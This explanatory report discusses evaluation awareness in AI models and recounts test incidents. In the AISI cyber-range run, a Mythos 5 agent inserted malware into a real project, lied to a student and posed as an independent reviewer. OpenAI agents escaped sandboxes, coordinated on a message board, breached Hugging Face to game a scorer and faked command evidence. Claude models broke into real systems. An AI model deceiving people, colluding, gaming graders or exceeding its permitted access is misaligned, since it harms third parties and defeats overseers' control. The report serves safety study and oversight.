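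Suppressing Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested had modest effects. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that the steered model cooperated somewhat more with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever had set it up, with limited effects on other evaluations. *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary, reports a similar result for Mythos Preview, with little effect on deception or power-seeking. Even with its awareness suppressed, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than an unaltered Opus 4.6. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic saw a slightly larger effect on deception and important omissions than in previous models, but still called it modest.

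If these models behaved well only because they recognised the tests, steering should have caused far more misbehaviour than it did. This is somewhat reassuring, but the method has a serious weakness because, according to findings thezvi discusses, steering makes the model mention tests less while doing little to reduce its unspoken awareness of them. A small change in behaviour could therefore mean either that awareness hardly matters or that steering hardly removed it.

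The rise in cooperation with misuse is also hard to interpret. Anthropic suggests that reasoning about whether a request is a test may help the model detect malicious users. If so, this reasoning would also help in real use, and steering would have disabled a working safeguard rather than exposed a hidden tendency. Researchers could check this by replaying real misuse attempts from a developer's logs, with and without steering. If the model normally refuses these requests but complies when steered, the reasoning helps protect people from real misuse.

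### When a model guesses the wrong purpose

Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models behaved in a test and in real use at OpenAI. In the test, an agent runs into a barrier, such as an error message denying it access, and passes if it doesn't try to get around the barrier. The researchers looked for similar situations in anonymised records of Codex, the company's coding agent.

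According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six models respected the barriers less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models did recognise the test, since their output identified it as one in 57.0 to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6 to 23.5% of real ones. If they had been behaving better because they were being tested, they should have respected the barriers more often in the test.

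The models' beliefs about the aim of the test seem to matter more. Runs succeeded 61.3% of the time when the model correctly guessed that it should respect warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material. In the latter case, the model presumably takes the warning for a trick and thinks it should ignore it.

A correlation like this could have other causes, so Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the models. Telling them that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the correct aim raised success substantially and naming the wrong one lowered it. Hsu and Arnesen acknowledge that they matched tests to real cases only approximately and that six models are a small sample. Still, the experiment is good evidence that awareness is not a single quantity that makes all behaviour look better.

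*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports a similar pattern in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. The model was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with a request when its reasoning described the request as a test of instruction-following than when it described someone testing the model's limits.

The earlier calculation needs one more term to cover such cases. If a model recognises a share a of tests and misbehaves at rate r₁ in those and r₀ in the rest, the test reports

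a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₀.

Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests, and shows the behaviour being tested for in 10% of the tests it recognises and 5% of those it doesn't. The measured rate is then 9%, nearly twice the rate in unrecognised situations. A developer who knows only that the model recognises most tests can't tell whether to adjust the result upwards or downwards.

Awareness of being tested can also distort capability tests. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised a public test of web searching and obtained the protected answers. Such a success is weak evidence of how well the model searches, though it does demonstrate some other skills.

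### Awareness without bad behaviour

Many models recognise a test and carry on as before. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous peralice (2026) put agents in an environment with a tempting shortcut and, in some runs, added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.1 took the shortcut in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. An evaluator would have had reason to worry about that model's cheating, but little reason to worry that awareness of the test was changing its behaviour.

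Fable 5.2's rate, by contrast, fell from 34% to 7%. peralice calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days and used one environment for this comparison. But if the result holds up, the reassuring observation that models often say "this is a test" without acting on it may be going out of date.

Some older models answer differently when told they might be monitored. Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, describes an experiment in which ten mostly older models had to follow a rule at the expense of a value such as sympathy. Averaged over 32 values, their compliance differed by about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on whether they were told that someone might monitor their answers. The prospect of monitoring gives a model a similar reason to behave differently as a test does, though the two aren't quite the same.

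Situational awareness also has ordinary uses. An agent needs to know which tools it has, what it can't see and whether it is changing a live system. Without that awareness, it would be worse at its job and sometimes more dangerous. An agent that strays out of a badly isolated exercise, for example, can only stop if it realises where it is. The UK AI Security Institute saw Astra correctly spot inaccuracies in a simulation, but warned that models in earlier incidents had attacked parts of a real environment after wrongly calling them simulated.

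A model's awareness that it is being tested cannot do much damage alone. A model that behaves well only in tests still needs another ability, such as breaking into networks or deceiving people, to cause mass harm outside them. Awareness matters mainly because it can hide how the model would use those abilities.

### How testers respond

The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to earlier models. Astra took over at the last turn, and another model simulated the tools' responses. Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these runs, far less than in Apollo's tests but more than Sol's 2.8%. OpenAI also had a model compare each replay with the original and pick the real one. That model wrongly picked the Astra replay 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

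In these replays, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had voiced awareness of being tested, the reduction was about 57%. Voiced awareness therefore doesn't explain the improvement, although unvoiced awareness still might.

In *How we measure alignment* (2026), OpenAI discusses the limits of its fixed tests. According to Infobae's summary, the company warns that an environment that convinces one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Inconsistent responses from simulated tools can reveal the test even when the conversation itself is real.

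*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, which studies open-weight models, reports that awareness of being tested depends more on whether the task is plausible than on how realistic the scenario is. Adding realistic detail, such as convincing office emails, may therefore not help much if the agent's job makes no sense. Removing instructions that prompted the models to reflect on their own thinking eliminated awareness, even in capable models.

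Developers can also keep descriptions of tests out of the training data, one of the measures that *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* surveys. This is difficult when researchers publish their tests and discuss them online, and it can't stop a model from inferring that a scenario is a test because it seems too neat.

Studying a model's internal states is a more promising way to detect awareness that leaves no written trace. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Mythos behaved as if it were in a test without mentioning this in its reasoning, so a monitor that read only the text would have missed the awareness. But researchers cannot check their readings of internal states against an independent record of what the model believes.

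Another approach is to observe real use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 sessions with coding agents for the research organisation Transluce. Severe cases of overstating success and severe cases of evading monitoring each occurred in around 2% of sessions. The sessions weren't staged, so their realism isn't in doubt. But observing real use can reveal a problem only after it has happened, and it is a poor way to find rare disasters. A type of misbehaviour that occurs once in 100,000 sessions would have about an 8% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of this size.

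Testers may not need to hide from models that they are being tested. *A framework for eval awareness* argues that a good evaluation draws out the behaviour the model would show in deployment, and a model might behave that way even when it knows it is in a test. Anthropic encourages Claude to behave consistently whether or not it suspects it is being tested. A developer can check this by running the same test with and without an explicit notice that it is a test, as peralice did. A large gap between the results is a clear warning, but a small gap is harder to interpret, because a model that recognised the test without the notice would have behaved the same way both times.

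## An agent that tried to deceive a software maintainer

A model that behaves well in a test and badly in real use is deceiving its testers only if it behaves well in order to make them believe something false. It may instead have misread its situation. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) recounts how, in an AISI test in July 2026, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a real piece of software and lied to the people who stood in its way.

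### Telling a lie from a mistake

A model that says something false may be mistaken rather than lying. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by asking about the same fact with and without pressure to lie. Suppose a model has to write as a carmaker's press officer, and a journalist asks whether the company has ever recalled a certain car. The role gives the model a reason to say no. In separate conversations, the testers ask the same model neutrally, in several wordings, whether the company recalled the car. If its answers are consistent, they treat them as the model's belief and compare that belief with what it said as the press officer.

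| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| True | The same | Honest and correct |
| True | The opposite | Lie |
| False | The same | Honest mistake |
| False | The opposite | Lie, although the statement happens to be true |
| True or false | Neither yes nor no | Evasion |
| Keeps changing | Either | No settled belief, so no lie |

Whether the company recalled the car affects only a separate accuracy score. In the original tests of 30 models, larger models scored higher on accuracy but not on honesty, and no model was openly honest in more than about 46% of cases. Later models were not always more honest. xAI's November 2025 model card for Grok 4.1 reports that the model lied in 49% of cases when it reasoned before answering and 46% when it didn't, compared with 43% for Grok 4.

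MASK measures whether a model will lie on somebody else's behalf, since the press officer's employer would obviously like a denial. It also tests only one statement, so a model's score doesn't show whether it would lie during a long job or could keep up a lie against someone who checks. The agent in AISI's test lied without being asked and kept up the lie for many hours.

### The attack on myNetwork

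Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran seven models 122 times on two versions of a cyber range called "Doing Life", in which an agent has to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. AISI let the agents use the open internet so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests.

The worst run lasted 34.5 hours and involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Gooding reports in *UK Cyber Test* that the agent searched the internet for terms from the fictional scenario, which happened to match two real developers. The agent wrongly concluded that the simulated network would automatically install the next version of their software, and that it could get into the network by putting malicious code in that version. Attacking a target through software it relies on is called a supply-chain attack.

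The agent then proposed a change to myNetwork, a real network-scanning program on the code-sharing site GitHub. The change fixed a bug but also contained hidden malware. To get it accepted, the agent researched the maintainers and wrote to them under invented names, in some cases sending malicious files. AISI could not establish whether the maintainers opened the files. The agent also left hidden instructions for any AI coding tools that might read the project's pages. Willison (2026) describes a diagram from AISI's technical report that includes a fake automated notice telling the next AI agent that the change had already been approved.

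Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas, had no connection to AISI or the project. According to Reuters' account in NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student*, more than 20 employers had turned him down for internships, and he was looking for software projects to contribute to when he noticed the malware. He posted a public warning, and the agent replied that nothing in its change "downloads or executes anything". *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes another of the agent's replies: "I don't think your warning is fair".

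The agent also edited its earlier posts, replaced the malicious code and said it had left the original in by accident. Then it used a second account to pose as an independent user who had reviewed the change and found it safe. According to AISI's summary of the agent's reasoning, it planned to post this a few minutes after its own reply so that it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated".

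By MASK's standard, this was a lie. The agent had written the malware, so it knew what the code did, and its reasoning shows why it wanted other people to believe otherwise. That reasoning takes the place of the neutral question MASK uses to establish what a model believes. Nobody told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone, whereas in 2023 evaluators had used GPT-4 to write misleading messages to a hired worker.

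The second account nearly worked. Demir began to doubt his conclusion when he saw two people disagreeing with him, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). He ran the code in an isolated environment, evaluated it with Claude's help, and confirmed that it was malicious. The test briefly gave the agent control inside that environment, but the agent didn't get out or obtain any login details. The maintainer then rejected the change. Demir told Reuters he had assumed he was dealing with a human "because it was clearly lying to me".

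This agent was convincing because it made it look as if two unconnected people agreed. The persuasion experiments would have missed this, because they measured how far a single conversation moves a stranger's opinion. The defence also depended partly on luck, since Demir was a volunteer with spare time and many small projects have nobody like him reading their proposed changes.

### Agents that found each other

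Agents in separate runs also began to work together. One Mythos 5 agent left the login details for its GitHub account in a public place, and agents in other runs found them and took over the account. They left instructions for one another on a shared page.

Accounts differ on why the agent made the details public. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that the agent leaked them so that other agents could use them. Gooding writes that it published them so that its malicious code could communicate through GitHub, which would make the first contact an accident. But AISI says that one agent offered to collaborate with others on the same challenge, so at least some of the later cooperation was intentional.

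GitHub eventually suspended the account, and Mythos 5 appealed while posing as a human. In the same run, its malicious code had executed in at least 53 isolated containers operated by GitHub. AISI found no evidence that it got any further.

### What the numbers count

AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

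| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11 to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5 to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 to 8% |

The count of 19 actions is misleading because most of them belong to one sustained effort. The malware, the false reviewer and the emails to the maintainers all followed from one agent's decision to get its code into myNetwork. The same conduct would give a much smaller number if counted by campaign and a larger one if counted by false message. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI itself ties the actions to "a few connected behaviors".

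Counting runs is better. If Mythos 5 and Sol had the same tendency to overstep, a gap this large between them would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But that figure is valid only if runs don't influence each other, and some of these agents used accounts that earlier ones had left behind. If three of the nine Mythos 5 runs went wrong only for that reason, six independent cases would remain, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 12% of the time.

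The 21% isn't a rate of deception either. In four Mythos 5 runs and the one Sol run, agents exposed attack tools on their own machines to the public internet. Sol also opened accounts with six internet services and passed four checks designed to keep out bots. These actions were reckless, but quite different from arguing with a student under two names. The zero for the other five models is weak evidence of good conduct, because they averaged only about nine runs each. A model that overstepped in a quarter of its runs would have about an 8% chance of completing nine runs without overstepping.

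### Four explanations

AISI's basic explanation is that the agent was persistent. It was trying to solve the range, and when its early attempts failed, it kept looking until it found a route that involved lying to people. Persistence is surely part of the reason, but it explains too little, since every agent in the test had a goal to pursue and 34 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs stayed within bounds.

The task was also harder than AISI intended, because agents on the newer, more difficult range received the older range's instructions by mistake. In the two most serious runs, those instructions ruled out the intended way into the network, so the agent wrongly believed it could succeed only by going beyond its task. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions, but adds that agents overstepped in some runs even with the instructions they needed. The mistake may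 therefore explain why the worst runs were so bad better than it explains why agents overstepped at all, although two runs are too few to be confident.

Another possible cause is that nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. The law firm Pinsent Masons lists this among the five contributing factors in AISI's technical report. AISI had not thought such instructions necessary for models with alignment training, which is supposed to teach them to respect limits that users take for granted.

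The agent's attempts to hide what it had done don't settle whether it knew it was breaking a rule. If it thought tricking people was a permitted part of the exercise, it would still have hidden the trick from them. Hiding the attack from AISI would be much stronger evidence that it knew.

The most charitable explanation is that the agent thought the developers were fictional, but the evidence for this is mixed. At one point the agent reasoned that "GitHub is genuinely real", according to iTnews, but it apparently still concluded that these developers were part of the scenario. AISI said in August that it couldn't be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. Scientific American reports that the institute called the episode its clearest example of sustained, "potentially deceptive" behaviour against a real person.

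That caution is right about what the agent knew, but the agent was lying either way. It tried to give a real maintainer a false belief about the code. Whether it believed he was real matters for predicting its behaviour elsewhere, because a model that lies only to people it considers fictional should stop once it learns they are real.

### Replaying the decision

AISI and Anthropic tested this prediction in follow-up work published on 23 October. According to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Mythos 5 continued its attempted attacks even after being told repeatedly that its targets were real people unrelated to the evaluation. When asked whether continuing would cause harm, it often acknowledged the risk and continued anyway. AISI also found that, in its reasoning, the model often justified its actions by treating real targets as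 simulated.

This considerably weakens the charitable explanation. If Mythos 5 had mistaken the developers for characters, clear information that they were real should usually have stopped it. It may not have believed the information, because a tester could also claim that a simulated person was real. But a model that dismisses such warnings is dangerous in real use too, whatever it believes.

The follow-up also weakens, though to a lesser extent, the explanation that the agent lacked instructions. An explicit ban on contacting the person might still have worked, because telling an agent that somebody is real and could be harmed doesn't forbid contact. AISI's technical report suggests that prompts that define the scope more clearly and discourage deceiving real people could help.

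Anthropic separately replayed the run from a particular point in the transcript. Mythos 5 started the GitHub attack in 83% of the replays, while three other models did so in 0 to 13%. All the models faced similar conditions, so the difficulty of the task can't explain the difference. One weakness of the comparison is that the other models had to continue work that Mythos 5 had begun. They might have handled the earlier steps differently and never reached that decision.

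The 83% also applies only once a run has reached that point. The overall chance of the attack is

P(attack) = P(reaching that point) × P(attack from there).

If one run in 43 led to an attack like the one on myNetwork, and the agent attacked in 83% of the runs that reached the point of deciding whether to attack, then only about 2.8% of runs reached that point (1/43 ÷ 0.83). The original decision was therefore typical of the agent in that situation, but the situation may have been rare. An agent used for millions of long tasks would still encounter many rare situations.

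The case involves two routes to harm, system failure and misalignment. The agent wrongly believed that myNetwork was connected to the range, and AISI mixed up the instructions. Both errors count as system failure. Lying to get the change accepted was misalignment, because nobody had intended the agent to do that. Correcting the instructions might have prevented this attack, but it wouldn't have reduced the model's tendency to lie.

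### The developers' answers

Anthropic replied that the test took place under "deliberately permissive conditions" that don't represent any of its production models, according to Digi24's *Cum a prins un student un agent AI*, a Romanian version of the Reuters story. AISI agrees that the set-up was unlike ordinary use. It says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, but that it can't yet estimate how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

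The reply gives a fair reason not to apply the 21% to ordinary customers. But the missing filters explain only why nothing stopped the agent, not why it chose to lie, which is more likely a result of the model's training. Cyber filters might also miss some of the deception, since a polite message from a supposedly independent reviewer contains nothing technically dangerous.

Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was not at all surprised that agents with open internet access and no cyber filters attacked real targets. This is a reasonable criticism of AISI, which admits that as models improved, it was too slow to revisit its decision to allow that access. AISI also had no monitoring that could block an action as it happened. Its security team noticed the agents only on 28 July, when general monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network, and then stopped every run within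 an hour. By then the agents had produced 212,840 messages, or more than 1,700 per run, far too many for staff to follow by hand.

AISI has since been adding tighter network controls, monitoring during the test, and checks that each task can be solved in the intended way. It has also scanned about 40,000 transcripts of earlier evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed.

A government institute disclosed its own failure in this case, and Reuters corroborated Demir's story from archived GitHub messages and emails written at the time. A publicity stunt is therefore a poor explanation for this case, though Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators wondered whether incidents like it were meant to show off powerful products.

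Independent review has been slower. In August AISI said it intended to have METR carry out a review and was still working out the scope. A separate agreement between METR and Anthropic covers four other incidents. The October findings came from AISI, which designed the test, and Anthropic, which made the model. Both have reasons to prefer some explanations to others, so an outside reading of the transcripts would add a good deal, especially on what the agent believed about its targets.

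### Other models in simulated tests

The behaviour in the July incident doesn't seem to be limited to Mythos 5. According to Kumari, AISI noted that other models had also carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulated tests. In Anthropic's replays, at least one of the three other models sometimes started the attack too.

A test that counts only completed attacks mixes propensity with skill:

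P(completed attack) = P(attempt) × P(success once attempted).

Suppose two models each attempt an attack in 40% of runs, and the more skilled one succeeds in 75% of its attempts and the other in 15%. They would complete attacks in 30% and 6% of runs, although they were equally willing to try. Testers would have to compare attempts to find out which model is more inclined to attack. Completed attacks matter more to a potential victim, and by that measure the more skilled model would be five times as dangerous.

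A model might also attack in a simulation because it realises nothing there is real. That would be reassuring only if the model could reliably tell simulations from real situations. Suppose it attacks in 30% of the situations it takes for simulations and never in those it takes for real. If it mistakes 5% of real situations for simulations, it will attack in 1.5% of real ones (0.05 × 0.3) without intending to harm a real person.

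## Test agents that attacked real organisations

Two weeks before an agent lied to the maintainers of myNetwork, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its own test records and found four cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems. None of the developers had intended these attacks. Each case could be a system failure, misalignment or both, depending largely on what the model knew when it attacked, which varied a lot between cases.

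### Two months of warnings at OpenAI

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to write a working attack on it. The agent proves that the attack works by retrieving a hidden flag, as in a capture-the-flag challenge. OpenAI ran the test without its usual cyber filters, in sandboxes meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. But all the sandboxes got software packages from the same internal service.

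In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces the behaviour to training tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from online documents that it couldn't open, and it tried but failed to break through the package service to reach them. Four days later another agent needed a missing file of protein data and left a note on the service asking other agents for it: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes on the service and added their own, creating an improvised message board. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, partly with information from the board.

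An OpenAI team saw some of this at the time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff saw no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the service, and investigators then found that the agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the board, and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July.

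Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand the significance of the message board. They treated the outage as a security problem and fixed the flaws they knew about, but agents with the same tendencies were running again the next day.

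### Five days in July

The agents got out again by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the package service.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and start a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face login tokens exposed online and shares them |
| 11 July | Agents extract data from Hugging Face's servers, then run their own commands there |
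| 12 July | Agents gain administrator-level access; most of the agents on the board stop running |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |
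| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the machines that process Hugging Face's datasets, took login details for its internal systems, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. They went from access to one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. They also proposed a change to Hugging Face's source code, but nobody merged it.

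Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The company contacted law enforcement before it knew who the attacker was. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said afterwards that he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

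OpenAI didn't suspect its own agents when it read about the intrusion. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure triggered an alert. Staff linked these agents to the intrusion when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files. OpenAI then shut down ExploitGym and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model involved.

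The company has since extended the monitoring of its models' written reasoning. It says the current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but it is much easier to design a monitor to catch an incident one has already studied, and the bigger problem in June was what people did after they were alerted.

### What the agents wanted

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release it.

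Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve as intended. ExploitGym's creators estimate that this is true of 30 to 40% of the target programs, because the given flaw doesn't allow the attack. In OpenAI's own tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

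(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted it and received full marks. But after reading the paper describing the benchmark, they believed that a scorer would go through their records and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, but the agents spent the next days trying to fool it, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly hoping to find out how it worked.

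Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and the solutions or records for 30%. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions. Both motives involved trying to cheat, but the difference matters for prevention because better protection of the answers would not have removed the more common one.

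The agents also acknowledged in their reasoning that they were going beyond their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". The investigators scanned 10 to 30 transcripts and found no agent that concluded hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the exercise. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in.

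A few agents hesitated. One called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but it kept using credentials it had no right to use. A Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune (2026) said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. The agents that broke into the company did so to get a passing score and don't seem to have been trying to do damage.

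In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents also falsified evidence by making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. All the cases the investigators found were small trials. The agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer. The investigators saw no reasoning about fooling people, though a technique that fools the scorer could also be useful against them.

### How 1,200 agents worked together

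About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Most had never been in contact with each other before they found it. One of them reasoned, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

An agent with a large budget soon became the coordinator. While active, it sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received tasks that originated with it. The agents developed rules for who could change shared files and when others could veto an action. These rules didn't always work. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and then went ahead. After a case of mistaken identity, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically.

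The agents learned some things that none of them could have learned alone. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can't see how the scorer handles that answer. On the board, agents near the end of their budgets agreed to leave behind small programs that would report to the others after the agents themselves had stopped. These volunteers gained nothing and risked failing their own tasks. Other agents tried experiments that could destroy their own target program, sometimes after a recruiter had pressed them to keep a promise.

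This willingness to help probably came from ordinary training. OpenAI trains its models to divide work among several agents through an official tool, and it found that some had learned to improvise other ways to communicate when the tool was switched off. Over one training run for the main model, the share of cases in which agents exchanged data they weren't supposed to exchange rose sharply.

The attack depended on a combination of four things. There were a great many agents, and they were skilled enough at hacking to find unknown flaws. They were also persistent, and the more reasoning OpenAI allowed an agent, the more likely it was to end up on the board. Finally, they had a shared memory, so later agents could use what earlier ones had discovered. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found signing keys and code that earlier ones had left behind, and used them to regain administrator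 access inside OpenAI.

A rough calculation shows how much numbers and shared memory can add. Suppose an attack needs five separate discoveries, and each agent has a 0.5% chance of making any one of them. An agent on its own makes all five with probability

0.005⁵ ≈ 3 in a trillion.

If 700 agents share what they find, the chance that at least one makes a given discovery is 1 − 0.995⁷⁰⁰, or about 97%, and the chance that the group makes all five is about 86%. These figures exaggerate the benefit because copies of one model tend to get stuck in the same places, so 700 copies are worth fewer than 700 independent attempts.

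Wijk and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. A single agent found both the Hugging Face login tokens and the first way to extract data from the servers, and many of the 700 mostly followed. By 13 July the agents still hadn't found a general way to fool the imaginary scorer.

The investigation has weaknesses. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The model made errors, tended to adopt the attackers' point of view, and could in principle have misled the investigators on purpose. OpenAI also chose the dates and could redact the report, though the investigators say that, apart from what they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their scope did not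 include how the behaviour arose in training, so readers have only OpenAI's account of that.

### Four break-ins by Claude models

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review the company began two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The review covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic could contact only two of the three at first, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

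In all six runs, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise in an environment built by the security lab Irregular. The prompt described the exercise as a simulation without internet access. The internet was available because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, so Claude could reach it without breaking out of the environment.

Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company whose name happened to match a real website's address. In four runs it couldn't reach the fictional target, found the real company and broke in. It took login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

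Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude obtained the company's credentials and used them to get further into its infrastructure. Early in the run, Claude had reasoned that on the real internet this would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. Its evidence was that it didn't recognise the issuers of some security certificates and that the date was in 2026, but the certificates were genuine and the date was correct. When automated scanners began installing the package, Claude took them for part of the exercise.

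An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application using basic methods. Later it noticed that the machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise. It concluded that the target was real and stopped without anyone telling it to.

Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident on 9 September. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the first search had missed it, and a wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others. OffSeq's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026) reports that the incident occurred in January 2026, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 obtained login details, gained administrator access to a third party's system, changed settings and read personal information. The model apparently acted on the assumption that the test permitted this, and it tried to give up after finding that it couldn't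 reach its intended target. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* adds that the same partner built all four environments.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. We can't tell from this figure how likely Claude is to attack a real system when it can reach one, because Anthropic doesn't say how many runs had an open connection or how many had a real target within easy reach.

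Of the three models in the July review, only the newest stopped. Anthropic says this is consistent with newer models behaving better but needs more testing. If exactly one of the three was going to stop, there was a one in three chance that it would be the newest by luck alone.

### System failure, misalignment or both

In the October follow-up to the myNetwork incident, Mythos 5 kept attacking after testers told it that its targets were real. In some of the runs here, the models discovered on their own that their targets were real, which provides a natural test for distinguishing system failure from misalignment. If a model stops attacking once it learns this, its false belief mainly caused the attack, but if it continues, something is wrong with what it is willing to do.

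| Case | Evidence for system failure | Evidence for misalignment | Most plausible reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Unsolvable tasks, a flawed shared service, alerts without a proper response | Agents knew the target was out of bounds | Both, but mainly misalignment |
| Opus 4.7 | Prompt falsely ruled out internet access; the names matched | Went on after recognising a real company | Both |
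| Mythos 5 | Same false prompt | Saw the problem, then argued it away | Both |
| Internal research model | Same false prompt | Went a long way before it stopped | Mainly system failure |
| Early Opus 4.6 | Same kind of misconfiguration | Read personal data and changed settings | Mainly system failure, on thin evidence |

The case for misalignment is strongest at OpenAI because the agents' main false belief was about the scorer, and they had no false beliefs about Hugging Face. Training also seems to have encouraged this kind of conduct. In one task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the website had no setting for it. The agent took full control of the machine and changed the time, and the training process rewarded it. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one training run. The company describes the Hugging Face incident as misaligned behaviour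 in a rare combination of circumstances.

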